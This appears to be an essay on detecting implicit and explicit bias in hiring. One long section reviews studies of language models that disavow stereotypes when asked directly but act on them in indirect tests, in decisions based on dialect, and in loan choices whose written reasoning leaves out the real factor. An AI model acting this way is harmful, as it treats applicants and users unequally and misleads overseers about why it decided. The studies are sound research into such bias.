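Which information the employer hides also matters. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had asked about records, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43% more afterward. When employers could no longer check whether an applicant had a record, they apparently relied on a stereotype about who was likely to have one. Similarly, an employer who wants to protect Laura from bias should hide her name but leave in her ten years at her last firm, because they are the best evidence of her commitment.

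Interviews can't be anonymous, but an employer can require managers to ask every applicant the same questions and score each answer against written standards. The manager could then no longer ask Laura about late meetings but David about his ambitions. In 2002 Jennifer Bragger and colleagues had people watch recorded interviews in which the applicant was visibly pregnant or not. The viewers were biased against the pregnant applicant, but less so when the interview was structured. Structured interviews also help employers predict job performance. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues ranked them as the best single predictor among common selection methods, with an average correlation of .42.

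Structure works partly by limiting how a manager can use his impressions. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, discrimination disappeared when people committed to their criteria first. An employer can do the same by deciding before the applications arrive that experience will count for 60% and education for 40%. This prevents the manager from giving experience more weight once he sees that David has more of it, but it doesn't stop him from giving David an 8 for an answer that would have earned Laura a 7. Having two people score the answers separately may reveal such differences, but not if they share a stereotype.

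A research contest with more than 20,000 participants suggests why such rules help. It tested 30 ways of reducing discrimination based on looks in an imaginary admissions task. Two methods made people both less biased and more consistent, and the most effective methods mostly gave people a concrete way to focus on the relevant qualifications. Employers can't rely on intuition to identify effective methods. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, people were poor at predicting how well six popular methods would work on a similar task.

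Taking discretion away from managers has drawbacks too. A fair-minded manager can no longer take into account that Laura left a job to care for her father, and a rule that requires ten years of unbroken employment will exclude her however neutrally he applies it. The employer therefore has to keep checking who gets hired after it changes the rules.

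## Language models that reject stereotypes when asked and still use them

An employer that distrusts its managers' judgment might give the applications to a language model instead. A language model learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, which contains the stereotypes of the people who wrote it. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues of a program that had learned the meanings of words from text alone. They reported that the program reproduced ten associations that psychologists had found in people, mostly with the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

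After the first stage of training, developers usually train a language model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to make it behave as they want. They call this alignment, and one of its aims is to stop the model from repeating stereotypes. An aligned model will normally reject the statement that women are bad managers, but it may still choose a man when asked who should lead a management workshop.

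Researchers call a model's bias explicit if it appears when they ask about a group directly, and implicit if it appears in an indirect test. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, stress that an indirect test does not show whether a model, or a person, is conscious of a bias. For models, "implicit" therefore describes only the kind of test. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, sorts the evidence into word associations, generated text and decisions.

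### Word lists and workshops

In spring 2024, Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 had done almost perfectly on direct tests. For example, when a question gave too little information to say which of two people was at fault, 98% of the time it correctly answered that it could not tell.

Their first indirect test adapts the IAT. The model is given a shuffled list of words, some about home and some about work, and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is the share of home words that get the woman's name, plus the share of work words that get the man's, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In a version about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and "boy" after five of the seven sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

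In the second test, the model has to make a decision. For one prompt, it writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggests who should lead each one. An unbiased model would give Ben the management workshop about half the time.

In both tests, the models on average showed significant bias against the disadvantaged group or in line with the stereotype on most of the 21 topics. Racial bias was the strongest. GPT-4 tended to recommend applicants with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for lower-status jobs and applicants with White names for higher-status ones. The models refused to answer a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, which suggests the word lists did not trigger the caution developers had trained into the models.

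GPT-4 was much less biased when asked about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and studying humanities 100% of the time. A model can say yes to everyone when it judges people separately, but if it has to divide two workshops between Ben and Julia, giving one to Ben means giving the other to Julia.

The word lists show the direction of a bias better than its strength. Suppose "office" is slightly more likely to follow Ben's name than Julia's in the text a model learned from. A model that always picks the more likely name will choose Ben every time, so a small difference in the text produces the highest possible score. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with people's scores on the IAT, which are based on response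 times.

### The same message in another dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect, a subtler cue to someone's group than a name. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and translations of them into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. The results were similar when they used unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

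The adjectives came from Katz and Braly's 1933 checklist and its successors, so Hofmann and colleagues could compare the models with nearly eighty years of American students. Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models linked the dialect with traits, including "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", that were more negative than anything the students had said about Black people, even in 1933. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive traits, such as "brilliant".

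The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a single text, they favoured conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

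These percentages do not estimate what would happen in real trials, because courts do not decide cases on a single tweet and the researchers compared only the outcomes they had supplied. But the comparison between the dialects is sound, because the matched texts had the same meaning. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text full of errors, and found that a general bias against unusual English could not account for the results.

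Training on people's ratings improved only what the models said about Black people directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the traits they gave when asked directly rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had not had this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had. The average for traits linked with the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

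### Where newer models stand

Both of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) compared direct and indirect cues in 11 newer models. In one example, a small Llama model declined to make a stereotyped judgment about a person described as Muslim or named Mohammed, but made it about "a person who prays five times a day".

To find such cues, they collected 140 candidates, asked 110 people which group, if any, each one brought to mind, and kept the 60 on which people largely agreed, such as wrinkles for old age. No cue for race passed, so the test does not cover race. In the main questions, the text gives no basis for choosing between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it.

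| | "Can't tell", group stated | "Can't tell", indirect cue | Bias, group stated | Bias, indirect cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

All eight open-weight models, whose developers publish their internal numbers so that anyone can run them, were more biased with indirect cues. When Vedula and colleagues replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as who had a blue pen, the models nearly always gave the right answer, so the extra sentences alone did not cause the guessing. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones. Bias about caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia, was by far the worst, averaging 0.60.

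The three closed models, which only their developers can run, also guessed more often when the cue was indirect, but their guesses were much less stereotyped. GPT-5-mini guessed on 58% of these questions, and its stereotyped guesses outnumbered the others by only nine percentage points. Guessing too readily makes a model unreliable, but not necessarily biased. The researchers gave the closed models only 600 questions to save money. One of these models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, still had a bias of 0.23 on caste.

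Closed models can still show implicit bias. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a word association test on Straattaal, a Dutch street language. All seven models tested linked Straattaal words with names common among people with a migration background, and standard Dutch words with other names. Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were among those with the strongest associations. Both are newer than any model Bai or Hofmann tested, though their developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in November 2026.

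When the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups outright, the associations were even stronger, and the larger models came close to the maximum score. Vedula and colleagues found the opposite when they stated the group. One explanation is that the Dutch test involves matching words to the people who use them, which a model can do from accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal. A model can link a dialect to its speakers without also linking those speakers to laziness. The result shows that recent models still make strong associations, but it is weak evidence that they are prejudiced.

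How a user reveals their group can also change the answers they get. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two small open-weight models the same tasks from users who either stated that they were Black, White or Singaporean, or wrote their instructions in a matching dialect. One of the models, Gemma 3, failed to complete the task more often when users said they were Black. It usually asked for the full prompt or otherwise avoided the task rather than refusing outright. When users instead wrote in African American English, this increase in failures nearly disappeared, but the answers became slightly more negative in tone.

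Haq and Saldías describe the dialect as a way around the model's safeguards. However, Gemma 3 also completed most tasks when the instructions were in standard English and gave no identity. The difference may therefore arise mainly because stating an identity makes the model more hesitant, rather than because the dialect makes it less hesitant.

### Why alignment can leave the bias in place

Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice against dialect comes from the web, where people both use and mock African American English. The web is also full of open racism, but developers know to look for that, so they filter it out of the training text and reward polite answers about racial groups. But the commonly used feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. The rating process can also add to the problem. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that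 the programs developers use to score a model's answers during training often give higher scores to standard English than to African American English.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment can also strengthen an implicit bias. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. In a direct prompt, they asked the model how far it agreed that "black" was related to a word such as "revolver". In an indirect prompt, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet".

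| | Before alignment | After alignment | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The researchers suspected that the aligned model was interpreting "black" and "white" as colours. To check this, they recorded the internal activity of a smaller version of the model, Llama 3 8B, as it processed the two words. They then inserted that activity into a new prompt that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour almost exactly as much as activity from prompts explicitly about colour. Activity from the unaligned model left the two answers about equally likely.

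Sun and colleagues infer that alignment gives a model safeguards that activate only when it registers race. They compare a model that does not register race to people who try to be fair by refusing to notice it.

Their evidence also allows a less worrying interpretation. If the model takes "black" to mean a colour, then pairing it with unpleasant words may reflect phrases like "a black mood" rather than a view of Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model paired the Black name with the negative word only 38.5% of the time, less often than an unbiased model would. This interpretation may also apply to the earlier results from Bai and colleagues, who found the strongest racial associations with the word "black" and weaker ones with names of African origin. But it can't explain everything they found, since GPT-4 recommended people for lower-status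 jobs on the basis of their names.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. People correct some first reactions when they have time to think, and Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning has a similar effect on models. They gave Bai's word lists to four families of models, with and without reasoning, on 15 stereotypes:

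| | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model. The GPT scores come from two models, which may differ in more than reasoning.

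Reasoning seems to reduce stereotypes in particular, rather than all of a model's associations. Apsel and Jones tested this with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear with pleasant or unpleasant ones. People restore peace and health, for instance, but cause damage and illness. The models linked "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Perhaps reasoning reduces stereotypes because it lets a model apply what it learned in alignment about treating groups fairly.

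Reasoning did help Llama 3.3 70B on another test. When Vedula and colleagues told it to think step by step, its bias with indirect cues fell from 0.39 to 0.18. A model can reason that the correct answer to their questions is the neutral one, that nobody can tell, whereas the word lists allow no neutral answer because the model must assign a name to every word.

Models don't have response times in the way people do, so Lee and Lai counted reasoning tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes before it answers. They told models to sort names by a rule that either followed the stereotype, with men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or reversed it. If the reversed rule takes more tokens, the model is doing more work to go against the stereotype, much as a person slows down on the IAT.

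OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average for the reversed pairings, and three other models usually showed smaller differences in the same direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens for them on race and gender. It also refused about a fifth of the tasks, mostly when the rule followed the stereotype, while o3-mini mostly refused when the rule went against it.

The count measures how much a model wrote, but not why. LaFollette and colleagues found that caution explains much of people's slowness on the IAT, and a model may likewise write more because an instruction looks sensitive. Claude's reasoning referred to the IAT by name in 16% of cases. A model that recognises the test may answer more carefully than it would when assessing job applications for an employer. The same doubt applies to the low scores that Apsel and Jones found, and they acknowledge that reasoning models may simply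 do better on this particular task.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

A model can give a sensible explanation for a biased decision, as people did in the experiments on casuistry, so an employer may not find the bias by reading the model's reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not mention religion either time.

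The researchers found such cases with counterfactual swaps, in which they changed one detail of each application. Suppose they swap a man's name for a woman's on 1,000 applications, and the model's decision changes in 90 cases. In 60 it accepts only the version with the woman's name, and in 30 only the version with the man's. The model then accepts women three percentage points more often. If the gender of the name made no difference, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 500 tries.

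This test is much easier to run on a model than on a manager, because a model can judge both versions independently and make thousands of decisions quickly. Arcuschin and colleagues tested some details on as many as 2,500 loan applications.

Their method also looks for biases that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and Marks chose by hand which biases to test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), the source of the 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. Arcuschin and colleagues instead had one language model read a few applications and suggest details that might affect the decision. Another program made the swaps, and a further check removed any detail that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed, so the remaining biases were ones that its stated reasoning mostly left out.

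Tests of seven models found known effects of gender, race and religion, as well as new ones. For example, one model favored applicants who spoke Spanish by four percentage points in its hiring decisions. The effects of gender and race on hiring were about three to five points. The 30% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a model that mentions a detail may still misstate how much it mattered. But the swaps do not depend on the model's explanations, so they can reveal a bias whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

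### Instructions and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. When Vedula and colleagues did this with their eight open-weight models, the average bias with indirect cues fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had about the same effect on average, though it slightly increased the bias of one model. Adding five worked examples to the fairness instruction lowered the average bias to 0.06.

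The examples may have taught the models something narrower than fairness. They came from the same collection of questions, and the models became much better at answering that they couldn't tell, which doesn't help an employer who has to choose between Laura and David. The examples also had less effect on caste bias, which still averaged 0.23.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can edit it to reduce implicit bias. Sun and colleagues recorded the activity that "black" and "white" produced in a prompt that was clearly about race, then inserted it while the aligned Llama 3 8B did the word-association task. This reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The edit worked best in the early stages of processing, as one would expect if the model must represent race before its safeguards can take effect.

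Attempts to remove bias usually try to make a model forget a group, but here making race more noticeable helped. The edited model still paired "black" with the negative word 71% of the time, which is far from neutral. If part of the original effect was about the colour black rather than race, the edit also changed the question the model was answering. An employer that rents a closed model can't make such edits. It can remove names from applications, but the models in these studies also reacted to dialect and religious customs, which are harder to remove.

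### Do word associations predict decisions?

A model does no harm simply by pairing "Julia" with "wedding". Researchers have long argued over whether people's IAT scores predict their behavior, and the same doubt applies to models. If a model's associations do not predict its decisions, a high score may be weak evidence of how it would treat Laura's application.

Bai and colleagues offer the best evidence that language models still use stereotypes they reject when asked. They had GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision. When its association score on the word list was one point higher, the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high. If GPT-4 discriminated half the time with a score of 0, it would do so 73% of the time with a score of 1. The word lists also predicted decisions better than a measure based on the numbers that OpenAI's software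 uses to represent words.

But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so after writing "Ben" next to "management", it may have given Ben the management workshop because that matched its earlier answer. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the decisions closely matched the word lists in content. Hofmann's results don't have this consistency problem, since the models judged jobs and verdicts without first listing traits. Their decisions still went in the direction that the traits would suggest.

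Where the models in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring tests had an unmentioned bias about gender or race, it favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names. This is the opposite of what one would predict from the word associations alone.

The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Arcuschin and colleagues tested later models and had them assess one applicant at a time, which had made GPT-4 less biased in Bai's study. A model might be slightly more likely to recommend interviewing Laura than David and still suggest her for the secretary's job when both are on the list. An employer can test for bias by swapping the names on its own applications and prompting the model exactly as it plans to in practice, with the same number of applicants in each prompt.

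## Whether detecting implicit bias matters more than detecting explicit bias

An employer with limited time and money may have to choose which kind of bias to look for. Stark, Krosnick and Scott, in *Taking Stock of Explicit and Implicit Prejudice*, write that companies and government agencies spent heavily on implicit bias training when many people thought explicit racism was no longer the problem. Greenwald and Newkirk (2024), in *Roles for Implicit Bias Science in Antidiscrimination Law*, make the strongest case for this emphasis, arguing that implicit biases "must account for much more damage" in total because most people have them and only a minority express bias openly.

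The argument for putting implicit bias first has four premises:

1. Implicit bias is more common than explicit bias.
2. Asking people about their views does not reveal it.
3. People cannot correct an influence they do not notice.
4. It does substantial harm.

Of the four claims used to argue that detecting implicit bias matters more, only the claim that it is more common compares it with explicit bias. The other three, that implicit bias is hard to detect, hard to correct, and harmful, support the conclusion only if they are less true of explicit bias. People also hide explicit bias, often don't want to correct it, and can use it to do great harm.

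### How common each kind of bias is

Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, analysed race IATs that 3.3 million Americans took on Project Implicit's website between 2007 and 2020, along with the preferences people reported when asked directly:

| | Prefer White people | No preference | Prefer Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| Asked directly | 29% | 60% | 11% |

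2.1 million people more readily paired White people with good words, over twice as many as said they preferred White people. Random error in the test probably doesn't explain the difference. Morehouse and Banaji counted D-scores above 0.15 as a preference for White people. Since most respondents scored above that cutoff, random error probably pushed more people below it than above it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The respondents chose to visit a website about bias, so they may not be typical of Americans. The two rows also use different measures, and a stricter cutoff on the IAT would have made implicit preferences look rarer. The most important weakness is that the 65% is the share of people who showed an association on the test, and nobody knows how many of them would treat a Black applicant worse without noticing.

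Suppose, though, that everyone who admitted a preference discriminates knowingly, and everyone who showed one only on the test discriminates unknowingly. Then 29% of respondents would discriminate knowingly and between 36% and 65% unknowingly, depending on how many people showed a preference on both measures. Explicit bias would do more harm in total if each knowing discriminator did 2.3 times as much harm as each unknowing one, and 1.3 times might be enough. A manager who refuses to hire women could easily do that much more harm than one who marks them down slightly.

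People still openly report prejudice. Over 90% of White Americans support racially integrated schools and reject laws against interracial marriage, according to Galvan and Payne. But Stark and colleagues cite a 2006 national survey that asked why Black students score lower than White students on standardised tests. Of the White respondents, 24% attributed this at least to "some" extent to racial differences in intelligence, and 20% to fundamental genetic differences. Someone can oppose segregation and still knowingly believe a stereotype that would count against a Black applicant. More recently, some measures of open prejudice have kept falling, while others have levelled off or risen slightly.

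### Hidden bias and unnoticed bias

Surveys miss some explicit bias too, because people conceal it. Stark and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more favourable opinions of Black people to Black interviewers than to White ones. Survey researchers began disguising their questions about race before psychologists proposed the idea of implicit bias. They asked, for instance, whether Black people were demanding too much, hoping to catch prejudice that people knew they had but wouldn't admit. Later studies found that most participants could see through the disguise.

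It is harder to show that people are unaware of a bias than that they conceal one. Greenwald and Newkirk's best anecdotal evidence of unawareness is that many people are surprised by their IAT results, but that surprise seems to come mostly from inattention.

An employer can't rely on biased managers to correct themselves, because those with implicit bias may not notice its influence and those with explicit bias may see nothing wrong with it. Once the employer detects the bias, a manager who wants to be fair may accept help, but one who believes the stereotype may refuse, and the employer can then overrule or discipline him.

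### What test scores and self-reports predict

Researchers have mostly studied harm by asking whether people with higher scores on indirect measures discriminate more. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. The behaviour ranged from how far people sat from a Black person to hiring decisions and votes.

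The correlations varied so much that Kurdi and colleagues considered any single average misleading. They estimated that 90% of correlations would fall between −.14 and .32. Much depended on method, with correlations averaging .37 across thirteen results from studies with the most favourable methods and .02 across six from studies with the least favourable. The favourable methods included using the standard IAT, testing an association closely related to the behaviour, and measuring how people treated one group compared with another. A donation to a White student group, for instance, is hard to interpret without knowing what the same person gave to a Black student group.

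The .37 correlation may mean that careful studies reveal a link that careless ones miss. But these studies' abstracts also presented the link as their main subject, and Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have given it that prominence only after finding it. The studies were also small, with a median sample of 40 people, enough to reliably detect only a correlation of about .43 or higher.

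Kurdi and colleagues found that indirect measures predicted behaviour about equally well whether or not participants were likely to realise that a study was about discrimination, and whether or not they could easily control what they did. If these measures capture unconscious bias, one might have expected them to predict behaviour best when people didn't realise what the study was about. For self-reports, the expected correlation with behaviour was .17 when participants were likely to know what the researchers were measuring and .07 when they were unlikely to know. People who can see the purpose of a study may try to act consistently with their answers.

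Two newer studies also compared implicit and explicit measures. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports the adversarial collaboration whose statistical model Schimmack disputed. It tested 2,114 White Americans, and the team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, two prominent critics of implicit bias research.

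| | Indirect measures, beyond self-reports | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kurdi and colleagues | Effect of .14 | Effect of .11, beyond indirect measures |
| *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* | Small effect | Small effect, but larger than for indirect measures |
| Axt and colleagues | About 2.5% of the variation in behaviour | About 45% of the variation in behaviour |

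An effect of .14 is about 2% of the variation (.14 squared), so the studies broadly match in finding that indirect measures add a little. Their findings on self-reports differ much more. One reason may be that Kurdi and colleagues included some far-fetched pairings, such as racial attitudes and smoking, to keep their estimates conservative, while Axt and colleagues chose established laboratory tests of discrimination.

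Axt and colleagues also used a model that allows for measurement error. Their 45% therefore describes a general tendency to discriminate across several tests, and an employer who asked a manager for his opinion of women could not predict his next decision nearly as well. The participants also had little to lose by admitting prejudice, whereas a manager knows he might lose his job for answering honestly. The collaborators agreed that researchers should next study organisations where people are accountable for their decisions.

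Axt and colleagues found some evidence that indirect measures predicted discrimination better among people who were less motivated to control prejudice, and among people with weaker executive function, the ability to direct attention and resist impulses. If this holds up, these measures are least informative about people who sincerely want to be fair, whose bias they are supposed to reveal.

### Why test scores are a poor stand-in for unnoticed bias

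A bias can be real even if a test fails to predict it. Suppose that 100 managers all rate an application half a point lower when it has a woman's name, and none of them notices. Because they are all equally biased, differences in their IAT scores could not predict who was more biased. Now suppose that 50 managers favour women by half a point, 50 favour men by the same amount, and the IAT identifies perfectly who does which. The correlation between IAT scores and bias would be 1, even though women would lose nothing on average.

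A correlation shows whether a test distinguishes more biased people from less biased ones. To measure how much bias there is, researchers have to change the name on an application and compare the ratings, as they do in an audit.

The correlations also don't show whether people are aware of their bias. Someone with a high IAT score may discriminate on purpose, and someone who openly endorses a stereotype may not notice when it affects his decisions. In the second case, his answer would predict discrimination that is still implicit. So the results of Axt and colleagues are good evidence that, at least in a laboratory, asking people is a better way to find out who discriminates, but not that most discrimination is explicit.

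Greenwald and Newkirk concede that no experiment can yet show whether implicit bias, as the IAT measures it, causes discrimination. They think it reasonable to treat the bias either as a cause of discrimination or as a sign of some unknown cause of both. Average scores might therefore be useful as a warning of discrimination, but we can't assume that discrimination will fall when scores do. Experiments that lowered scores have hardly changed behaviour.

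### Small effects that add up

A bias that makes little difference to one decision could still do great harm over a career. Kang (2024), in *Little Things Matter a Lot*, compares this to baseball. A batter's skill explains only about a third of 1% of the variation in the outcome of a single at-bat. But a typical player bats about 550 times a season, and over that many at-bats the difference between a good and a poor batter is worth millions of dollars.

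The best-known illustration in employment is a computer simulation that Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published in 1996. Their simulated company had eight levels and began with equal numbers of men and women. Some employees left at random, and the company replaced them by promoting the people with the highest performance ratings from the level below. Ratings had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but men received a small bonus. With a bonus of about 2 points, gender accounted for 1% of the variation in ratings, yet women ended up with 35% of the top jobs. With a bonus of about 4.6 points, gender accounted for 5% of the variation, and women ended up with 29%.

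A small bonus has a large effect at the top because very few people have exceptional ratings, and moving the average slightly changes their number a lot. If women's ratings average 50 and men's average 52, both with a standard deviation of 10, then:

| Rating needed | Women who reach it | Men who reach it | Women's share of those who reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 46% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 43% |
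| 70 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 39% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 35% |

The simulation depends heavily on its assumptions. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) repeated it in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that men's advantage takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to build up, and only if the bonus stays constant and people leave at random and at a low, steady rate. When the chance of leaving depended more on how well people performed, bias had less effect. They suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than trying to reduce bias in evaluations.

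Two of the original researchers found in a later simulation that biased ratings alone could not explain how few women reach the top. In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) tried to reproduce a company in which women held 17% of senior jobs, but even with a 5% bias, women's share stayed above that. They then divided jobs into "line" jobs, which run the main business, and "staff" jobs, which support it. This division alone reduced women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Combined with a 5% bias, it reduced their share to 5% in large companies. An employer that looked only for biased ratings would therefore miss much of the problem.

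Kang describes a similar calculation that Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek made about police stops. They imagined two police forces, one whose officers all scored one standard deviation below average on implicit bias and one whose officers all scored one above. Assuming a correlation of .148 between scores and behaviour, the lower-scoring force would make 9,976 fewer stops of Black people in a year, equal to 5.7% of all stops. But the two forces are two standard deviations apart, while attempts to lower scores have usually moved them by less than 0.30 of a standard deviation. At that rate, a change of 0.30 would prevent about 1,500 stops, and only if the associations behind the scores cause the stops.

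In another of Kang's examples, a law firm decides every month for eight years whether to keep each junior lawyer. A White lawyer has a 99% chance of being kept each time, and an Asian lawyer has a 98% chance. The White lawyer's chance of lasting all 96 months and becoming a partner is 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%, and the Asian lawyer's is 0.98⁹⁶, or 14%. This one-point monthly difference is larger than it looks, because it makes the Asian lawyer twice as likely to lose her job each month.

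Kang accepts that such simulations are stylised. A more serious problem is that he compares different kinds of correlation. He puts the average correlation between implicit bias scores and behaviour at .165, almost five times the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which doctors take seriously. But the aspirin figure relates a treatment to what happens to the people who receive it, while the .165 relates a decision-maker's score to how that person treats others. As the example of the 100 managers shows, the second kind of correlation can be high when women lose nothing on average, or zero when they lose a lot.

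A better starting point is the effect of an applicant's group on real or simulated decisions. *Bias in Context* takes this approach in a meta-analysis of hiring experiments that varied candidates' gender and qualifications, and concludes that small biases in hiring evaluations have big consequences.

Small effects can add up with either kind of bias, so this is no reason to put implicit bias first. In the 1996 simulation, the bonus for men does the same damage whether or not the managers know they are giving it. Explicit bias might even add up faster, because a manager who believes that women leave sooner can apply that belief in every decision.

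### What the label does to accountability

People judge discrimination more leniently when they hear that it resulted from implicit bias. In four studies reported by Natalie Daumeyer and colleagues in 2019, participants held perpetrators less accountable when the bias was described as implicit rather than explicit, and often thought they deserved less punishment.

Leniency may be right for people who were unaware of their bias. But the evidence is rarely good enough to show that a particular person was unaware. An employer who attributes every disparity to implicit bias gives managers who discriminate knowingly an excuse that is very hard to disprove.

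The idea of implicit bias can also make it easier to hold someone to account. Kang describes *State v. Gill* (2019), in which a Kansas appeals court upheld a finding of biased policing. An officer had approached two Black men because they were allegedly "staring hard" at him. A dissenting judge complained that the court was branding the officer a racist. The majority replied that nobody was doing so, because the question was whether racial bias, "conscious or unconscious", had affected his actions. The judges could therefore find that he had broken the law without deciding whether he was a racist.

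Focusing on what managers think can also draw attention away from an organisation's rules. Greenwald and Newkirk use the term "systemic biases" for practices that disadvantage a group while staff are only doing their jobs, which could include requiring ten years' unbroken employment. They believe that implicit and systemic biases together do substantially more harm than explicit bias, but admit that nobody can yet estimate precisely how many people either affects, or how badly. If most of that harm comes from rules, testing managers for implicit bias won't remove it.

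### Are people to blame for bias they haven't noticed?

Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for implicit bias. Jennifer Saul argued in 2013 that people should not be blamed for a bias they are completely unaware of, if they have it only because they live in a sexist culture. She added that they may deserve blame if they do nothing after learning that they probably have such biases. Jules Holroyd puts more weight on what people can do in advance. A manager may be unable to stop a stereotype from influencing him as he reads job applications, but he can ask someone to remove the names first.

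Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly argued in 2016 that responsibility also depends on what a person in a particular role ought to know. A hiring manager today can read the research on implicit bias, which was not available in 1980, and his job gives him a good reason to do so.

Other philosophers ask whether an implicit bias belongs to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tamar Gendler's idea of an "alief", a habitual bundle of perception, feeling and impulse that can conflict with what someone believes. Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond unevenly to reasons. He doubts that people are directly responsible for the actions these attitudes cause, since those actions may not express their values. Robin Zheng separates what an action reveals about someone's character from what they owe others. On her view, the manager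 may not be a bad person, but he may still owe Laura a fair second look, just as someone who breaks a neighbour's window by accident still has to pay for it.

If Saul is right, there is a special reason to detect implicit bias. A manager who has seen good evidence of his own implicit bias can no longer plead ignorance. Detecting explicit bias doesn't change his responsibility in this way, because he already knew about it.

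### Harder to detect or more important to detect

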